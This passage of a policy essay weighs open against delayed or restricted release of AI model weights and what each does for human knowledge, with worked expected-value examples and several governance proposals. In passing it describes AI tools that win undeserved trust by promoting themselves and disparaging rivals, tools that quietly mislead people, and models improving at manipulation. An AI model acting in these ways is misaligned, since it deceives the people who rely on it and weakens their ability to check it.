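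The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that this remedy needs a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. The objection is serious because such a power might never give up control. After two centuries, the people running the reflection could easily decide that it should continue.

How developers release their models would affect the quality of the discussion. Open weights would let dissenters build their own assistants instead of relying on a few operators, but sufficiently capable models would also let somebody take irreversible action before the discussion was over. A long reflection therefore seems to need wide access to models that help people reason and firm control over models that can be used to take such action, which is hard to arrange when the same model can be used for both.

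### Whether openness makes escape easier

In the two-assistant example, suppose some people in each generation test both assistants and choose the reliable one, while the rest still copy others. If 5 per cent of people test, a society where 40 per cent initially use the reliable assistant still ends up with only about 6 per cent using it. If more than one person in nine tests, everybody eventually uses the reliable assistant, whatever share used it at the start. A minority of testers can therefore lead everyone else to the reliable assistant, as long as other people ask them and they can tell which one is reliable.

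Open release could increase the number of checkers, but Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that access to models is only part of the problem. It predicts that as AI takes over more research and programming, building reasoning tools such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers will depend mainly on computing power. Getting people to trust the right tools would stay hard, because an early tool that wins undeserved trust may keep recommending itself and disparaging its rivals, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. It would also stay hard to ensure that a tool leads people towards the truth on questions where nobody can check its answers. A tool that led people away from the truth without anyone noticing would be epistemically misaligned.

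Forethought recommends open and auditable tools, so that communities can examine how a tool works, measure its behaviour and settle disputes about it from a record. How much this would help depends on what the tool is for:

| Tool | Main difficulty | Likely benefit of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Getting suitable data for tests | Some, since training data can show whether a model already knew the outcome |
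| Tracking misinformation | Making sure that people's trust is deserved | Large, if users trust the inspectors |
| Conceptual research | Telling a real clarification from a satisfying one | Small, since it can expose a bias but cannot confirm a conclusion |

Publishing a tool's weights helps guard against trust lock-in because each community can then choose who inspects the tool. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests that groups with different politics could train their own truth-seeking AIs and see where the AIs agree. Agreement might persuade people who would never believe a rival's expert, although it proves less if the models share errors.

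A charity that downloads a strong model may still lack the computing power to turn it into a good tool. As a compromise, Forethought proposes that organisations with good incentives but little money evaluate the tools that richer ones build. Cheaper development also helps dishonest people. Forethought thinks responsible people tend to have more of the editorial judgement and expertise currently needed to build a good misinformation tracker, whereas anyone with money can buy computing power.

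Published models also preserve a record of earlier opinion. If people and models spent thirty years repeating each other's mistakes, someone could compare a 2026 model's answers with those of newer models. The 2026 model would have its own errors, but they could not have come from those thirty years of repetition.

None of this would much help Gooen's camps, whose members could already use a more accurate AI but don't want to. They are more likely to change their minds if they have to deal with people outside their camp, as they would on a jury or in a mixed workplace.

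### Subjects without quick feedback

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the long reflection, raises an objection that applies to both open and closed models. AI already thinks faster and more cheaply than people and knows more than any of them, yet he finds it surprisingly unhelpful outside fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers can train a model intensively in those fields because a computer can check its answers. Models also get better at manipulating people, because people's reactions provide quick feedback. Philosophy, long-term strategy and even much of economics lack such feedback, so AI helps much less with them. Dai says he can't trust a model to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable, even when he asks it to think hard.

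Forethought drew a similar distinction in 2024 between building technology and understanding the world, adding that politics distorts understanding more. The formal proofs among OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts also fit the pattern. But Dai's evidence about other subjects is mostly his own experience, and a model can help a philosopher without settling a question, for example by finding an objection she had missed. One person who replied to Dai expects models to get better at monitoring their own reasoning. Dai has some hope that current training methods will stall outside mathematics and programming, and that developers will then find an approach that reasons better about everything else.

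If he is right about the present direction, AI will give people new powers sooner than it helps them decide how to use them. Forethought warns, for example, that a society could hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that deserve moral concern. Open release could widen this gap by spreading technical ability faster, as could closed release if companies train only for what sells. Open weights would at least let philosophers try other ways of training a model without waiting for a company to expect a profit, but they would still need a way to tell whether the training had worked.

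## Delayed and partial release

A company that won't publish its newest model could still give outside researchers last year's model, or publish its safety research and keep its code private. Either could give society much of the benefit of openness at less risk. The size of that benefit depends on what the company holds back and whether it ever releases the rest.

### What to share and what to keep

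Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety methods seems to him unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025 with a joint evaluation exercise. Lawfare notes that they used only publicly released models, possibly because they feared that cooperating on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

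Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about a developer's values, goals and governance. It should help projects whose goals many people share, and rivals who trust a project have less reason to neglect safety to beat it. He suggests that companies could build more of this trust by owning shares in one another. But AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, which notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, argues that shareholdings among AI companies make the antitrust problem harder. A company that owns shares in a rival profits from the rival's success, which reduces its incentive to race but also its incentive to expose the rival's mistakes.

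Bostrom sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do now and what developers expect next. People could prepare better, and a government could see when it needed to step in, but developers might race harder if they learned how close their rivals were. One compromise is to tell only officials and experts. Its supporters might cite Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, where they think public involvement held up useful technology. Others would reply that the issue is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders. Bostrom doesn't take a side. The compromise has a clear disadvantage for a society's knowledge, because people outside the selected group can't correct errors in forecasts they never see.

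His main doubts concern scientific ideas and source code, since sharing them brings competitors closer together. Whether to share them may still depend on timing. If the dangerous stage of AI development is far enough away, ideas that developers publish now would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore share its work early and stop sharing later.

Bostrom objects, though, that a developer that can stop being open later has made no credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Venzke (2024) reports in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that the US Federal Trade Commission raised a similar concern, warning companies against using temporary or partial openness to consolidate power in the long run.

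Bostrom does not assess the release of model weights separately. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the public can keep them permanently, but the developer has not committed to publishing the next model's weights, as users of Alibaba's Qwen models have found.

### What waiting is worth

Delaying a model's release is useful if somebody learns something from the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would be useful for two years. If it is harmless, publishing its weights brings 10 units of benefit a year. There is a 5 per cent chance that it will prove harmful, in which case publishing it brings no benefit and does 300 units of harm.

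If the developer publishes at once, the expected value is

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4

If it waits a year, learns which kind of model it has, and publishes only a harmless one, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting gives up 9.5 units of expected benefit in the first year but avoids 15 units of expected harm, so it is better by 5.5 units, even though the model is very probably harmless.

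However, a developer that waits may never publish. It may come to depend on the income from selling access, or a government may never give permission. If a harmless model is never released with probability q, waiting is worth 9.5(1 − q), which is less than 4 once q exceeds about 0.58. The longer a model would stay useful, the smaller this risk has to be for waiting to make sense.

| Years of use | Publish now | Wait a year, then publish if harmless | Waiting loses if q exceeds |
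|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 32.5 | 38 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 85.5 | 6% |

The harm avoided is the same in each row, but the loss from never publishing grows with every year the model would have been useful. Few people will want everyday answers from a ten-year-old model, though researchers may want to study it for much longer.

In practice q may be high. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. But at least one delayed model was released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI announced an open-weight model and then delayed it, citing safety. OpenAI released that model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Keeping it closed would have been awkward for the company after the public announcement.

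The example assumes that a year's wait reveals whether a model is harmful. If tests miss a share m of harmful models, waiting is worth 9.5 − 15m, even if the developer publishes every model that passes. Waiting is the worse choice once tests miss more than about 37 per cent of harmful models.

The example also leaves out hosted access. Suppose that selling access to a harmless model gives society half the benefit of publishing it, and that hosting a harmful one does no damage. Over two years, hosting the model without ever publishing it is then worth 9.5, compared with 4 for publishing at once. Over ten years, it is worth 47.5, compared with 80. Hosting the model for a year and then publishing it if it is harmless is worth more than either, at 14.25 over two years and 90.25 over ten.

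Waiting is pointless if another developer is about to publish an equally risky model, because the outcome is worth about 4 either way. Özcan and colleagues give a possible case from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't measure those dangers, so R1 may have been the safer model. But nothing would have stopped DeepSeek from publishing it if it had been just as dangerous.

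### Four proposals

Several proposals would take at least some of these decisions away from the company that profits from the model.

| Proposal | What opens | When | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exchange | Weights of capable American models | On a schedule, after risk tests | Independent evaluators | Labs must publish to claim antitrust protection |
| Apertus | Weights, training data, code and methods | With each version | Swiss public institutions | Their own commitment to openness |
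| Research commons | Computing power and frontier models, for researchers from many institutions | No timetable | No governing body yet | Nothing yet |
| Capability limits | Any model without dangerous abilities | After it passes tests | Evaluators applying set thresholds | Law |

### Weights in exchange for antitrust protection

American labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes giving this protection only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk tests. This partly answers Bostrom's objection, because a lab that later stopped releasing open models could lose its antitrust protection.

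The exchange would help most with spreading knowledge, since people could plan around the next release instead of hoping for one. It could also help with variety and accuracy. The Manhattan Institute reports that in US government tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, even in English and when the testers ran downloaded copies. The exchange would give people who need to run their own model more alternatives to DeepSeek's.

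Open weights can also speed up correction, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. When the company's security team tried to use leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. More open models from other countries would make such a team less dependent on continued releases from China.

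The value of a delayed release depends largely on the length of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail leading closed American ones by just over four months. If labs published each model a year after launch, comparable open models would already have been available for nearly eight months, so the late release would contribute little to the growth of knowledge. It would still help researchers check earlier work, because they could examine a model that millions of people had used and repeat old experiments on it after the company had retired it.

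The Manhattan Institute admits that only a narrow range of models would qualify. A model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away a lab's intellectual property. In some years, perhaps no model would meet all three conditions. If the best Chinese open model already had abilities that the evaluators considered too dangerous, no American model could both match it and pass their review. Labs might then keep their legal protection while publishing nothing of value.

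The labs may also decide that antitrust protection isn't worth releasing their weights for. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former federal antitrust officials doubt that labs need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Just Security argues that the law is still too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers discuss security with their counterparts at other labs. But the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. If that guidance reassures the lawyers, labs will have little reason to release weights in exchange for protection.

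Congress would have more to offer labs that want to slow development together, as Amodei proposes, because they might still need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats, a possible model for AI safety, doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them. In return for an exemption, lawmakers could ask the labs to release weights on a schedule, although this would also reduce the labs' lead, which makes a pause possible.

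### Switzerland's public model

Public institutions make the language model Apertus, so it requires no agreement with a company. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025. PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* reports that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens from over 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40 per cent of the data was not in English. The institutions published the training code, datasets and checkpoints along with the weights, so outsiders can trace a suspect answer to its possible sources or study how an error developed during training.

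The model is therefore very good for checking and spread. It may also add more variety than another fine-tune of Llama or Qwen would, because its makers trained it separately and chose their own data. How much variety it adds depends on whether its errors differ from those of other models, and its language mix alone isn't enough to show that they do.

DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs the Apertus model in its own newsroom to search transcripts of debates in the cantonal parliament. Its journalists can trace how a politician's position has changed and look for contradictions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company.

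Apertus is much less useful for getting the best available answers. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* claims only that the model competes with top open models of similar size. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. The Swiss team is training a successor for release in 2027. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the team, says it will be the largest model their own infrastructure can train, so Switzerland's supercomputer limits how close Apertus can get to the frontier.

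Another reason Schlag gives for building a weaker model is that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites Anthropic's suspension of Claude in June as the best-known example. A public model can be worth its cost as insurance even if most people prefer something else in normal times, as long as enough engineers keep using it to know how it works.

According to Blick, another disadvantage of open models is that their makers get little feedback from everyday use. Since September, the company Proton has let users of its AI assistant choose Apertus 1.5 and, if they explicitly agree, share anonymised chats with the research team. This gives a public institution some of the evidence that closed developers collect every day. But it doesn't restore the public record that forums used to provide unless the team also publishes what it learns.

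### A research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski calls for something far bigger, a research commons that would bring together researchers from universities and industry and give them frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. In June 2026, scientists at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build it.

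Konwinski accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest labs, since training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars. He hopes a smaller budget would lead its researchers to designs, safety techniques and tests that rich labs overlook. The commons would therefore mainly help the growth and variety of knowledge. A scientist with an unfashionable idea could test it near the frontier without first convincing OpenAI or Google that it would make money.

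His main precedent is the internet, which grew quickly because its designers kept the basic protocols open to anyone. The comparison supports shared standards better than a shared frontier laboratory. Once engineers had written an internet protocol, anyone could copy it for almost nothing. A commons, however, would need new computers and new training runs every few years, so one government budget cut could leave its researchers studying old models.

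Konwinski does not name a funder, a governing body or a rule for releasing what the commons produces. A committee would have to decide who gets computing time, and it might favour the same approaches as the companies. If members kept the results to themselves, the commons would be another closed laboratory. Publishing everything would carry the same risk of misuse that any other developer faces, and Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs".

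Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute doubts that community-run models can ever match those of the big labs. In extracts in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs...*, Chalmers prefers that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern how people use AI in their own fields. The labs would then have to satisfy many institutions instead of one regulator. That could protect medical or academic standards, but none of those institutions could run the model if its developer withdrew it.

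### Releasing only models without dangerous abilities

Özcan and colleagues propose a cautious alternative with several tiers of access. Developers could freely publish any model that can't do serious harm, which would include most models. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download its weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a protected environment that doesn't give them the weights.

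Such limits preserve much of open release's benefit to the checking, variety and spread of knowledge, because a historian or a nurses' association doesn't need a model that can help design a virus. They do less for the growth of knowledge because they restrict the most capable models. Requiring approval for access can also exclude people for the wrong reasons. For example, a committee used to judging biologists might reject a philosopher or an amateur with an awkward question.

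A fixed threshold also restricts more models each year as AI improves. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually exceed every safe tier, leaving most of the world without access to them. If nearly every useful model could give dangerous help in biology by 2035, a threshold set in 2026 would by then be a general ban on open release. Regulators could partly avoid this by raising the threshold as defences improve, for example once companies that make DNA to order reliably refuse dangerous requests.

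Much also depends on what happens when test results are unclear. The US telecommunications agency NTIA proposed in 2024 that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with set thresholds, and act when the risks became significant. Under that approach, a model with unclear results stays open. According to AI Frontiers, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed bills that would instead license open release only for low-risk frontier models. Under such a law, an unclear result could keep a model closed indefinitely.

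Results are likely to be unclear because nobody has settled on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods and other groundwork that don't yet exist. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* warned in June 2026 that even the Trump administration didn't know what would make a powerful model safe enough to release, and would refuse every request until it had a standard. This prediction was too pessimistic about Fable 5, which the government allowed back within three weeks, but case-by-case decisions make q hard to predict. Third Way, which favours mandatory testing, argues that decisions like the one to suspend Fable look political even when they aren't.

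In August, the administration told AI companies that its voluntary testing framework wouldn't cover open-weight models. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would add paperwork without giving equal protection. An opposing article in Tech Policy Press argues that whatever justifies supervising closed models also applies to open ones. It also discusses the common objection that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. That objection is sound for tests of the safeguards alone, but evaluators can instead test what a model does after the safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

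AI Central points out that a company that helps write safety tests or set their thresholds can influence whether and when a rival's model passes. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the labs' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper open models also threaten their business. Labs know more than anyone about their own models, so regulators need their evidence, but somebody without a product to sell should set the threshold.

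National limits also leave other countries free to publish. In his Anthropic post, Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons, because that is in China's interest too. Limits that covered only biological weapons would be easier to agree on than limits on every danger, and would let developers publish far more models.
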